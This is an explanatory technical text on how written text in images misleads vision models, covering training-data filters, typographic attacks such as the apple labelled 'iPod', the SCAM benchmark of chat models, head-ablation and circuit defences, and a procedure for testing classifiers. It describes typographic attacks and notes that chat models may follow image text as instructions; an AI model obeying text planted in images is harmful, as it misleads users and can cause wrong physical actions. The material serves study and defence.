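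Dropping the images with text raised accuracy by about two points, although it removed more than a third of the data. The gain shrank to 0.3 points with a larger network. Blurring the text did not improve accuracy.

Blurring may have failed because the captions stayed the same. If someone blurs the title on a book cover, a caption that only repeats the title no longer describes anything visible in the image. The image is then effectively mislabelled, and a model can learn little from the pair.

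Blurring weakened the text shortcut somewhat. When the researchers wrote the name of a wrong class on each ImageNet photograph, the model trained on all the original pairs was right 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the model trained on blurred text and 69% for the model trained after images with detected text were dropped. The last two may differ because the detection software missed some words. If it finds one word on a poster and misses another, dropping the image removes both, but blurring leaves the second word legible.

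### T-MARS

Dropping every image with text also removes many useful pictures, such as a wine bottle with a label. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, proposed a more selective filter. They first examined 500 pairs from LAION by hand and sorted them by what in the image matched the caption:

| What matched the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Objects, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
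| Objects, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both objects and text | 19.1% |
| Text only | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

T-MARS, short for Text Masking and Re-Scoring, is meant to remove image-caption pairs that match only through text. Software finds the text in each image and covers it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. CLIP then scores how well the masked image matches the original caption. A wine bottle with its text covered still matches "vintage wine" fairly well, but a book cover may no longer match its title. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring half of the pairs and trained a new model on the rest, with the images unmasked.

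The method only has to find the text in an image, without reading it. Maini and colleagues estimate that it therefore needs about a tenth of the computation of an older filter, which reads the text and drops the image if any five consecutive characters also appear in the caption.

Among the 500 pairs, T-MARS dropped 95 of the 103 that matched only through text. It kept 46 of the 96 that matched through both text and objects, compared with 21 for the older filter. But it dropped more than half of these pairs, which it was meant to save. It also dropped 76 of the 234 that matched through objects and had no text. Some such losses are unavoidable if the method always drops half of the data, because only a fifth of the pairs match through text alone.

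Maini and colleagues also tested which kinds of pairs are worth keeping. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs, added more pairs of one kind at a time, and measured how accuracy changed. Pairs whose image showed the object in the caption improved accuracy by similar amounts with or without text in the image. Pairs whose image matched the caption only through text lowered accuracy slightly more than mislabelled pairs did. But they had made these text-only pairs by writing a caption on an unrelated picture, so apart from the writing the pairs were mislabelled too, whereas a real book cover at least shows what a book looks like.

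### Comparing the remedies

The table gives the zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with and without each remedy:

| Study | Remedy | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 12 million pairs | Drop all images with text | 36.0% | 40.9% |
| Cao and colleagues, 1.1 billion pairs | Drop all images with text | 68.7% | 70.8% |
| Cao and colleagues, 1.1 billion pairs | Blur the text | 68.7% | 68.3% |
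| Maini and colleagues, 64 million pairs | Drop images that share text with the caption | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| Maini and colleagues, 64 million pairs | T-MARS | 26.3% | 32.5% |

T-MARS has the largest gain, but the studies used different data, networks and amounts of training, so only the gains within one study are directly comparable. None of these comparisons used the same data to test T-MARS against dropping all images that contain text.

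Masking the text seems to be essential to the gain from T-MARS. T-MARS drops half of the pairs, while the older text filter drops about 14%, so some of the gain might come from removing more poor matches of every kind. But when Maini and colleagues dropped half of the pairs by ordinary CLIP score, without masking the text, accuracy fell slightly to 25.7%.

It is hard to predict how much these remedies would help a large modern model. Maini and colleagues found that the gain from T-MARS grew as they increased the number of image-caption pairs from 2 million to 64 million, but Cao and colleagues found that the gain from dropping text shrank when they used a larger network.

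### The cost to reading

A model trained on images without text has little chance to learn to read. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using separate OCR software, but they did not measure how much reading ability is lost.

Lin and colleagues measured it using BLIP, a vision-language model that can answer questions about images and write captions. They trained copies of BLIP on different sets of three million image-caption pairs, then trained each copy further on the tasks below. The first two tasks mainly require recognising what an image shows, and the last three require reading.

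| Task | Random pairs | Images without text | Images with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about ordinary photographs, accuracy | 71.1% | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| Captions for ordinary photographs, score | 115.6 | 116.2 | 108.9 |
| Questions about text in photographs, accuracy | 15.4% | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Captions that mention text, score | 53.7 | 41.5 | 92.1 |
| Finding the image for a caption that mentions text, accuracy | 56.3% | 31.8% | 70.1% |

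Removing the images that contain text barely improved the first two results and substantially lowered two of the three reading results, so it is a poor choice for a model that has to do both kinds of task.

More repetition did not always improve reading. Models trained on the image-caption pairs that depended most heavily on text did worse on ordinary photographs, and several of their reading scores also fell. The researchers conclude that developers need a careful mix of images.

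T-MARS may preserve more reading ability because it keeps some images with text and trains on them unmasked. Its main results do not report reading tasks separately, so they do not show whether it does.

### Models trained without class labels

Like networks trained on ImageNet, networks trained without class labels may pass a text shortcut on to the classifiers that developers build on them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied this in the preprint *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to the Berlin research institute BIFOLD.

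They compared CLIP with networks trained by SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two methods that use images alone. Both methods make altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the network to represent copies of the same image similarly.

To find out why a network represents two images as similar, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an extension of LRP, the method that revealed the horse tag. BiLRP divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image. For example, if one number in the network's output is 3 for the first image and 2 for the second, it adds 3 × 2 = 6 to their similarity. If LRP assigns 2 of the 3 to a logo in the first image and 1.5 of the 2 to a logo in the second, the pair of logos accounts for 2 × 1.5 = 3 of the 6.

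For two ImageNet photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity depended on a logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks themselves. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each network's output to distinguish eight kinds of truck and van, and tested it with a logo added to every photograph:

| Network | Original photographs | Logo added |
|---|---|---|
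| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| CLIP with text features removed | 85.2% | 85.0% |

The logo reduced accuracy noticeably only for CLIP. For the last row, the researchers removed the features in an early layer that responded most to text. This nearly eliminated the logo's effect without lowering accuracy on the original photographs.

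The small classifiers learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, so they could have learned the link between the logo and garbage trucks from those labels. CLIP's training made the text easy for the classifier to use. The result also fits the earlier finding that adding a garbage truck watermark had little effect on VGG-16, a network trained with class labels.

PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images, also seemed to rely on text. BiLRP attributed the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 radiographs to text-like annotations. A classifier built on the network gave false alarms for ten of only 25 test images without COVID-19 from one source (40%) and for none from the other. The researchers did not report testing the classifier with the annotations erased, so other differences between the sources may have caused the errors.

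SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which were trained without captions, avoided the logo shortcut in this test but used a different one. In photographs of fish, they responded to the people holding the fish, and their accuracy fell by 3.6 and 7.5 points, respectively, on a balanced set of photographs that all contained people.

### Reading without captions

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, so text in the images is useful. However, CLIP was also trained on different images than the other networks, so the truck experiment can't separate the two causes.

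Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained CLIP on two billion web images with captions and a second network, Web-DINO, on the same images without captions. They then connected each network to a language model, trained each pair to answer questions about images, and tested it on 16 question sets, including four about documents, charts and other text.

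The researchers also used a vision-language model to select images for training. It found text in 50.3% of the images, close to the share in LAION-2B, and charts, tables or documents in 1.3%. Each network went through two billion examples, so those with fewer images repeated them more often. The average scores were:

| Network | Training images | Questions about text and charts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
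| CLIP | All | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| Web-DINO | All | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Web-DINO | Only images with text | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| Web-DINO | Only charts, tables and documents | 40.4 | 53.7 |

A network can therefore learn features useful for reading without processing captions, and the choice of images matters a great deal. With all the images, CLIP had a clear advantage in reading, so captions probably help too. The finding that SimCLR and Barlow Twins ignored the truck logo may not hold for image-only networks trained on images that contain a lot of text.

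The experiment measured how well the networks could support reading, but it did not test whether a classifier built on them would use text as a shortcut. A network may represent both a word and an object well, and the next stage of training may then determine which one the classifier uses.

### Training sets that favour text

Cao and colleagues removed images with text, but some recent developers add them. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) describes a vision-language model whose training data include LAION-2B and artificial images made by printing text in various fonts and colours on natural scenes. The developers also corrupt the text in some document images. The model can learn to read slightly damaged words but has to infer severely damaged ones from the context.

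*DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) describes a more specialised model, with 70% of its training data for reading, 20% for general vision and 10% text without images. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that compresses and reconstructs images. Its developers used OCR software to find images with a lot of text and prioritised them so that the model would learn to keep letters legible.

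These examples show that filters can serve opposite purposes, but not how common each approach is. Two of the three models specialise in reading documents or reproducing images, and neither is a general image classifier. Removing text from the training data would work against those uses.

This filtering problem may still affect general vision-language models. The MiniCPM-V 4.5 team used CLIP to remove captions that did not fit their images. Since CLIP tends to give high scores to captions that repeat words printed in the image, this step probably kept many pairs in which the caption matches only those words.

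## Objects with a false label attached

People still recognize an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" stuck to it, but in 2021 CLIP classified one as an iPod. A typographic attack misleads a vision model in this way, by placing a wrong word in the scene or on the image. Many newer models make the same mistake, though the best ones make it much less often.

The classifiers that relied on the horse tag and the carton watermark responded to how those particular marks looked. CLIP can read, so changing the word on the label changes its wrong answer.

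### The apple and the iPod

The apple test, which used zero-shot classification, comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), a study of what the units inside CLIP respond to. The study also includes a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" written across it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. According to The Decoder, a news site, the word "pizza" also caused CLIP to classify a dog as a pizza.

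Such extreme probabilities can come from small changes in similarity. In an invented example, a picture of an apple has a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of an apple" and 0.25 to "a photo of an iPod". With a temperature of 0.01, the odds are e⁵ to 1 in favour of "apple", which gets 99%. Adding a label that reads "iPod" raises the similarity to "iPod" to 0.33 and leaves the similarity to "apple" unchanged. The odds become e³ to 1 in favour of "iPod", and "apple" drops to 5%. A low probability for the right answer therefore doesn't mean that the network has failed to detect the object.

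Goh and colleagues also found units that respond to both pictures of something and related text. One unit responds to pictures of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a poodle made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

A unit outputs a single number, which can be high because of either a piggy bank or some dollar signs. Later layers cannot distinguish the two from that number alone. Other units may still distinguish them, but the shared unit raises the score for "piggy bank" either way. Such units are useful for matching web images with captions, which often repeat the words in the image.

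### How the SCAM photographs were made

The apple and the meerkat are single examples. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of everyday objects to measure how often such mistakes happen. Each photograph shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase handwritten on it. In one, a clock stands next to a note reading "taxi". Nine people took the photographs with different smartphones, in homes, shops and streets. The collection covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases.

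The researchers made two more versions of every photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In the other, they added the same word back digitally in a standard typeface. Comparing the original photograph with the blank-note version is a removal test in which only the writing changes.

They tested 99 CLIP-type models. Each model had to choose between two names for each photograph, the object and the written word. Guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy well below 50% means that the model usually chose the word. Some of the results were:

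| Network and training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x4, OpenAI | 98.2% | 32.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-L-14-336, OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| ViT-B-32, LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-bigG-14, LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16, WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

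The network in the first row is the same kind as in the apple test. Its prediction matched the handwritten word for about two thirds of the photographs.

Across all 99 models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and the digital ones by 36. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites the first figure both as "26%" and, correctly, as 26 percentage points. For a model that starts at 98%, losing 26 points takes it more than halfway to chance accuracy.

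The average understates the problem for models that people might use. Thirteen of the 99 models, all trained on relatively little data, scored only 73% to 91% on the photographs with blank notes. The handwritten words changed their accuracy by less than two percentage points, probably because these models had barely learned to recognize text.

However, the test always offered the written word as one of the two answers. A classifier with a fixed list of classes could not output "taxi" in response to a note with that word unless "taxi" was on its list.

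Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text is a good substitute for handwriting in such tests. Among CLIP-type models that scored above 90% with blank notes, handwritten and digital words gave the same result for about 85% of the photographs. When the results differed, usually only the digital word misled the model, perhaps because its letters were clearer. Digital text is therefore convenient for comparing models, but it can overstate how often handwriting would mislead them.

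### Training data, image encoders and size

The training data made a large difference. Several networks of the same design, ViT-B-16, were trained on different selections from a web collection called CommonPool, and all scored about 98% when the notes were blank. When the notes had handwritten words, the network trained on unfiltered data scored 88.7%. Selecting image-caption pairs whose captions resembled ImageNet classes raised this to 91.8%, and selecting pairs whose images resembled those classes raised it to 91.0%. Selecting pairs by their score from OpenAI's CLIP lowered it to 71.2%.

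This fits the earlier finding that CLIP gives high scores to captions that repeat words in the image. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passes on the older model's weakness. The filtered data may instead have helped the network learn more in general, including how to read.

A network of the same design trained on LAION-2B scored 69.2%, but it had also gone through more than 25 times as many examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of longer training.

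The image encoder, the part of the model that processes the picture, also affects the score. Among OpenAI's models, the transformers averaged 43.6% and the older ResNets 35.8%. Transformers cut an image into square patches, and models with smaller patches tended to do worse, possibly because smaller patches preserve more detail in the letters. ViT-bigG-14 was an exception, scoring fairly well despite its small patches.

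SigLIP models, which learn from each image-caption pair separately rather than comparing all the captions in a batch, averaged 75.8% on one dataset, compared with 69.0% for CLIP models. But each average covers only two models. The smaller SigLIP and CLIP models differed by one point, so nearly all of SigLIP's advantage came from the larger models.

The number of weights in a CLIP-type model had no noticeable relation to its accuracy on the labelled photographs. Larger notes reduced accuracy more than smaller ones did.

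### Chat models

Westerhoff and colleagues also tested chat models, which combine an image encoder with a large language model. The prompt asked what the image depicted, offered the object and the written word as options, and required a one-letter answer. The number in billions (B) after some names is the size of the language model or of the whole system:

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
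|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Larger language models generally did better, although the 12B version of Gemma did worse than the 4B one, and Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than a much smaller LLaVA model.

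The LLaVA results are the most informative because all three models use the same image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336. On its own, this encoder chose the right name for 34% of the photographs. The 34B LLaVA model was right for 85%, so the encoder's output must have contained enough information to identify most of the objects.

The researchers trained a LLaVA model with an encoder that lost only 25 points on the labelled photographs, compared with 65 for the original encoder. The new model was no more accurate on these photographs than the old one, and it did worse on other tests. This was a single preliminary experiment, but it suggests that an encoder's score doesn't reliably predict how a chat model built on it will behave.

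### Attention heads that carry text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, studied how a written word comes to affect CLIP's answer. A vision transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers. It also keeps one list that belongs to no patch, called the class token. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between these lists. CLIP uses the final class token as its summary of the image, which it compares with the captions.

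The researchers put wrong class names on ImageNet photographs and trained two simple classifiers on the class token after each layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word. Accuracy for objects rose gradually from layer to layer, while accuracy for words stayed low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end.

Next, the researchers looked for the heads responsible. When a head updates the class token, it gives a weight to every patch and to the class token itself, and these weights add up to 1. They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's weight on patches went to the text. If a head put 0.1 on the class token, 0.6 on patches with text and 0.3 on other patches, its share would be 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

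In ViT-B, the smallest network, only a few heads had unusually high shares, all in the second half. The head with the highest share also put more weight on patches when unedited photographs contained text such as watermarks or copyright tags.

A head that favoured the bottom of every image would also score highly, so the researchers tested whether the selected heads affected the answer. The probability of the written word fell when they made these heads put more weight on the class token itself and less on the patches, and rose when they did the reverse.

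### Switching the heads off

Dyslexify switches these heads off without retraining the network. It ranks the heads by their share of attention on text, then removes their contributions to the class token one head at a time. A head stays off if this improves accuracy on images with false words. The process stops before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

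Hufe and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet classes. They also tried a simpler defence, using OCR software to find the text and blurring it before CLIP processed the image. The accuracies were:

| Network | Heads off | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after | False word, before | False word, after | False word, blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% | 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
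| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% | 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% | 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% | 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% | 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Switching off at most a tenth of the heads recovered most of the lost accuracy and changed accuracy little on ordinary images. It also improved accuracy by 9 to 31 points on photographs with real handwritten notes. These results are good evidence that those heads carry much of the misleading information.

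Blurring worked better than Dyslexify for every network, most of all for ViT-G. But it requires running OCR software on every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the network once. Blurring is simpler, and it is the better choice for someone who only wants the right answer on images like these.

Switching off the heads also impaired reading. When the networks had to choose the right word from a short list, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-bigG's from 74.8% to 54.5%. The larger network could still read more than half of the words, so some information about text must have reached the class token by other routes. This may be why false words still had some effect.

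In a CLIP-type model for diagnosing skin lesions, false labels lowered accuracy on one set of images from 84.1% to 62.1%. Switching off the attention heads involved in reading text raised it to 81.4%, and accuracy on unlabelled images stayed about the same. Diagnosing skin lesions requires little reading, so losing that ability would rarely matter.

Dyslexify may be less effective for chat models because it protects only the class token. LLaVA and similar models also use the lists for the individual patches, which still contain information about the text. These lists may also explain how the 34B LLaVA model could identify objects that the encoder's own summary got wrong.

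### Tracing the connections

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) looks at the connections between components instead of whole heads. A head may pass useful information along one connection and misleading information along another, so removing a single connection can do less damage than removing the whole head.

To find the connections that carry a false word, researchers used pairs of images that were identical except that only one contained text. They replaced the signal on one connection with the signal from the image without text. If the answer hardly changed, they left that connection out. The remaining connections formed a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce the mistake.

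They then weakened the text signal in this circuit. Let v be the average difference between a component's outputs with and without the text, after scaling the outputs to the same length. For an output h, the correction is:

c = (h · v) / (v · v)

new h = h − α × max(0, c) × v

The strength α controls how much of the signal to remove. Suppose v = (0, 2) and h = (3, 4). Then c = 8/4 = 2, and the new output is (3, 0) with α = 1 and (3, 2) with α = 0.5. If c is negative, the output points away from the text direction, so the correction leaves it unchanged.

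On ImageNet photographs with large false words, the correction reduced the share of images that CLIP classified as the written word from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy on these photographs rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, still below the 57.0% that the uncorrected network achieved on photographs without text. The correction lowered that figure only slightly, to 55.8%. In the test with text around the border, however, it lowered accuracy on photographs without text by about seven points.

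Circuits of the same size made from random connections did not have this effect. But Żukowska and colleagues built their circuits from 13 words known in advance, whereas Dyslexify selects heads that respond to text in general. A defence meant to work against any word would need to be tested on words that were not used to build it.

Corrections in early layers also worked, although Hufe and colleagues found the important heads in later layers. The two results are compatible because the network has to process the letter shapes in the patches before a later head can copy information about the word into the class token.

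### Newer models and better prompts

The chat models in the SCAM test date from 2025 or earlier. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, still reports that vision-language models tend to treat text in an image as evidence of what the image means. It also notes that chat models may follow such text as an instruction, which is a different problem from misclassifying an object.

*Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on a related conflict by asking them about the appearance of printed text. The best models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, read the words almost perfectly. But no model identified the style, such as bold or italic, more than 34% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The paper also cites an earlier test in which models asked for a text's font tended to report what it said.

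*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (Kashkash et al., 2026) used 300 images in which one phrase appears in sharp outlines and another in soft shading over the same area. People read the shaded phrase correctly 96.3% of the time. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read most of the outlined phrases but at most 1% of the shaded ones. When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the models read at least 93.7% of the shaded phrases.

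These results suggest that recent models can still miss what an image shows when sharp, legible text competes with it. But one study is about the appearance of text and the other is about two pieces of text, so neither measures how often a 2026 model would mistake an apple labeled "iPod" for an iPod. GPT-4o's 96.8% is a reason to expect that the best models would seldom do so.

Better prompts have not helped much in these tests. Westerhoff and colleagues added the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt, because earlier work had suggested that more informative prompts would reduce the effect of false words. The models chose the written word about as often as before. İncidelen and colleagues told models, step by step, to read the outlines first, then ignore them and read the shading. No model got more than 1% of the shaded phrases right.

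The two failures may have different causes. In the second test, the models apparently could not extract the shaded letters when the outlines were present, and instructions could not supply that missing information. In the SCAM photographs, the models recognised nearly all of the objects when the notes were blank. Reasoning about the note and the object separately might help there, but the one-letter answers left no room for it.

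### A household robot in simulation

False labels can also affect a robot's actions. Iranmanesh and Liu tested how false printed labels affected a simulated household robot that used CLIP to help recognise objects. The labels had their intended effect in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). In some of these, the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object.

The 59 trials came from a set of 1,199. The robot completed few of its tasks even without the labels, so the researchers kept only the trials in which they could separate the labels' effect from its ordinary failures. With so few trials, the result could be off by about 12 points in either direction from chance alone. It shows that a false label can affect a robot's actions as well as its classifications, but not how often this would happen in a real home.

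### When a label should decide

Labels are usually correct, so relying on them can be reasonable. In an invented example, an object's appearance makes it 99 times as likely to be an apple as an iPod, but its label reads "iPod". If these are the only two possibilities and labels in such pictures are right 95% of the time, the label favours "iPod" by 19 to 1. Assuming the two clues are independent, the combined odds are 99 to 19, or about 5 to 1, in favour of "apple". If labels were right 99.9% of the time, the odds would be about 10 to 1 in favour of "iPod".

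For a closed tin, whose appearance says little about its contents, even a moderately reliable label should decide.

The classification task can also be ambiguous. A picture of an apple with a note reading "iPod" contains both the fruit and the word, but the zero-shot labels may not include one that mentions both. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and a web caption for such a picture might well include "iPod".

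Ambiguity can't explain all the mistakes, though. In the colour-word test described earlier, CLIP usually followed the written word even when the options explicitly described the ink colour. The SCAM prompt asked chat models what the image depicted, so for a clock labelled "taxi", "clock" is a much better answer than "taxi", and GPT-4o nearly always chose the object.

Relying on the label is a shortcut when the task is to name an object in plain view, and it works only when the label is true. The Dyslexify results support this, since CLIP recognised ordinary objects about as well with the attention heads that carry text information switched off.

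## How to test a dataset and a classifier for text shortcuts

A developer can test for a text shortcut by first searching the training images for writing that is correlated with a class, then editing images or taking new photographs to check whether the classifier relies on that writing. *UNMASK* uses the same order for classifiers of written text, because a model may rely on only some of the correlations in its training data. Starting with the data also gives the developer a list of words to try on the classifier.

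### Step 1: Count the words in each class

The developer runs OCR software on every training image and records which words it contains. Each pair of a word w and a class c then gets a score:

score(w, c) = ln( P(w | c) / P(w) )

Here P(w | c) is the share of images in the class that contain the word, and P(w) is the share of all images that do. A score of 0 means the word is as common in the class as in the whole dataset, and a positive score means it is more common in the class.

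In an invented example, a dataset has 26 classes of groceries with 100 photographs each:

| Word | Coffee photographs | Other photographs | Score for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bremen" | 1 of 100 | 0 of 2,500 | 3.26 |
| "roast" | 60 of 100 | 10 of 2,500 | 3.10 |
| "net" | 50 of 100 | 1,250 of 2,500 | 0 |

"Bremen" ranks first, although it appears in only one photograph and can hardly matter. A simple fix is to ignore words that appear in fewer than, say, ten images. Another is to multiply the score by P(w | c), which gives 1.86 for "roast" and 0.03 for "Bremen".

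Scoring words one at a time can also miss a shortcut that depends on the presence of any text. If every brand of soap has a different name, no name may score highly, even though nearly all the soap photographs show a brand name. The developer should also score "any text" as if it were a word. The software has to read other scripts too, since a program set to read English could miss the Chinese watermark on photographs of cartons.

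George, Mircic and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-Grained Product Class Recognition for Assisted Shopping*, made an early version of such a word count for 3,235 pictures of groceries in 26 classes, though to help shoppers rather than to find shortcuts. When someone typed a brand name into a shopping list, their program used the counts to look up the product's class. If the word appeared in several classes, the user chose from a ranked list, typically of about four classes.

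George and colleagues got nothing useful from running OCR on whole pictures, so they had to first locate the areas that probably contained text and then read each one separately. They also discarded areas of 230 pixels or less, which mostly held details such as the product's weight. That made sense for a shopping list, but someone looking for shortcuts should keep small text, because a watermark or hospital tag may be small.

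Text detectors can also report text that isn't there. Smirnov and Tewari found that their detector often did this when a room had letter-like shapes or patterns. They also trained a classifier to recognise pictures with overlaid text. It missed 6% of these pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. Such a classifier can help a developer separate watermarks, which cropping or erasing may remove, from package labels, which may require new photographs.

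A high score shows that a word could help to predict the class. It doesn't show whether the word is proper evidence, or whether the classifier can detect it after the developer has shrunk the images. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) therefore scores each attribute of a dataset for utility (how much it helps to predict the label) and detectability (how well a model can recover it from the image). In a collection of skin images, the original height, width and year of the pictures scored highest on the two measures combined. A model could still partly detect the original height and width after the researchers had resized and cropped every picture to the same dimensions, which is a reason to check whether a fix has removed the cue.

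### Step 2: Train a text-only baseline

Next, the developer greys out everything except the areas with text and trains a new classifier on these images. If this classifier does better than chance on held-out images, the text areas contain information about the class. The mammogram experiment with the breast erased worked in much the same way.

This baseline can find patterns that the word count misses, such as a typeface or a hospital's style of marker. But the sizes and positions of the text areas may also reveal the class. A second baseline, with each text area filled with a flat colour, measures how much. Suppose guessing gives 50% accuracy, the first baseline reaches 70% and the second reaches 65%. Most of the information then comes from the text's position and size rather than the letters.

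A high score does not show that the original classifier uses the text. In the experiment with planted captions, the networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture even when the caption was always correct. A low score is not conclusive either, because the software may have missed some of the writing or the developer may have had too few images to train on.

### Step 3: Mask the text, then mask an equal area elsewhere

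The developer now tests the original classifier on copies of held-out images with the text covered. A fall in accuracy could come from losing the text or from the patch itself, which hides part of the image and looks unnatural. The fair comparison is therefore with a control mask, a patch of the same size and shape placed somewhere without text:

text effect = accuracy with control mask − accuracy with text masked

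The control mask should cover a part of the image similar to the part under the text. If the text is on a packet, a control patch on the wall behind it would hide nothing useful to the classifier, and the text would seem more important than it is. Several control patches in different places are better than one.

Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning*, tested how much each part of an image affected a network's certainty. They used small pictures of clothes with a square planted in a fixed place for each class. They divided a picture of a sneaker into 49 patches and replaced each one with the matching patch from 50 pictures of shirts. The network's certainty fell much more when they replaced the patch with the planted square than when they replaced any other.

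For some of the shirts, however, swapping that patch had little effect because the replacement patch from the shirt was also bright. The choice of filling can hide a shortcut, so a developer should try at least two fillings, such as a flat colour and a texture copied from nearby. Hagos and colleagues caution that in other datasets, changing other parts of the image might have a larger effect than changing the misleading part.

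A vision transformer processes an image as a set of square pieces, or tokens, so a developer can leave out a token instead of painting a patch over part of the image. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removed one token at a time from ImageNet photographs and checked whether the important ones lay outside a box drawn around the object. This could catch a watermark in a corner, but not the label on a packet, which lies inside the box. A long word also covers several tokens, so removing one may leave enough of the word to recognise.

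If the text effect is large and the control is good, the classifier depends on the text in these images. A small effect does not rule out a shortcut, because the classifier may use another cue when the text is missing. For example, a classifier might answer "soap" if it detects either a brand name or a picture of bubbles. If a packet has both, covering the name would not change the answer, but putting the same name on a packet of cheese would still produce "soap".

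### Step 4: Add text to images of other classes

An insertion test can reveal that mistake. The developer adds several kinds of text to the same images, matching their size, colour and position, and counts how often the answer changes to the class in question:

- a word that scored highly for the class in step 1
- random characters from the same script
- characters from a script that is rare in the dataset
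- a blank patch, as a control

If the blank patch has no effect, comparing the word with the random characters helps show whether the classifier responds to that word or to writing in general. Each script needs a separate test because networks can respond very differently to different scripts, as they did with the watermarks in the ImageNet-W experiments.

Another option is to spread the text evenly over a test set. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes an experiment with handwritten digits in which every training image of a 6 had a watermark. One test set kept this pattern, and the other had the watermark on 20% of images chosen at random from all ten digits.

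Suppose a network labels a digit "6" whenever it detects the watermark and never otherwise, and correctly labels all unmarked digits other than 6. It scores 100% on the first test set. On the second, it mislabels the watermarked digits that aren't 6 (18% of the images) and the 6s without a watermark (8%), so its accuracy falls to 74%. The developer should report the two kinds of error separately because they have different consequences. For example, a product scanner might mistake cheese for soap because of a printed word, or it might fail to recognise soap with no word on it.

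Insertion tests show what text can mislead a classifier, but not how often such text will appear in use. The added text may also look artificial. Placing a printed sticker in front of the camera takes longer than editing an image, but is more realistic.

### Step 5: Photograph the same object with less and less packaging

For household goods, a developer can test the packaging directly by photographing each object four times, with the same camera position, surface and light:

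| Photograph | What changes from the one before |
|---|---|
| In its ordinary package | – |
| With the lettering covered by tape of a matching colour | The text |
| In a plain container of the same shape | The colours, pictures and other decoration |
| Unwrapped | The container's shape and material, and how much of the contents is visible |

The control is a fifth photograph, with tape over an equal area that has no lettering. For the last photograph in the table, liquids and powders need a plain bowl or glass, which adds a new object to the scene.

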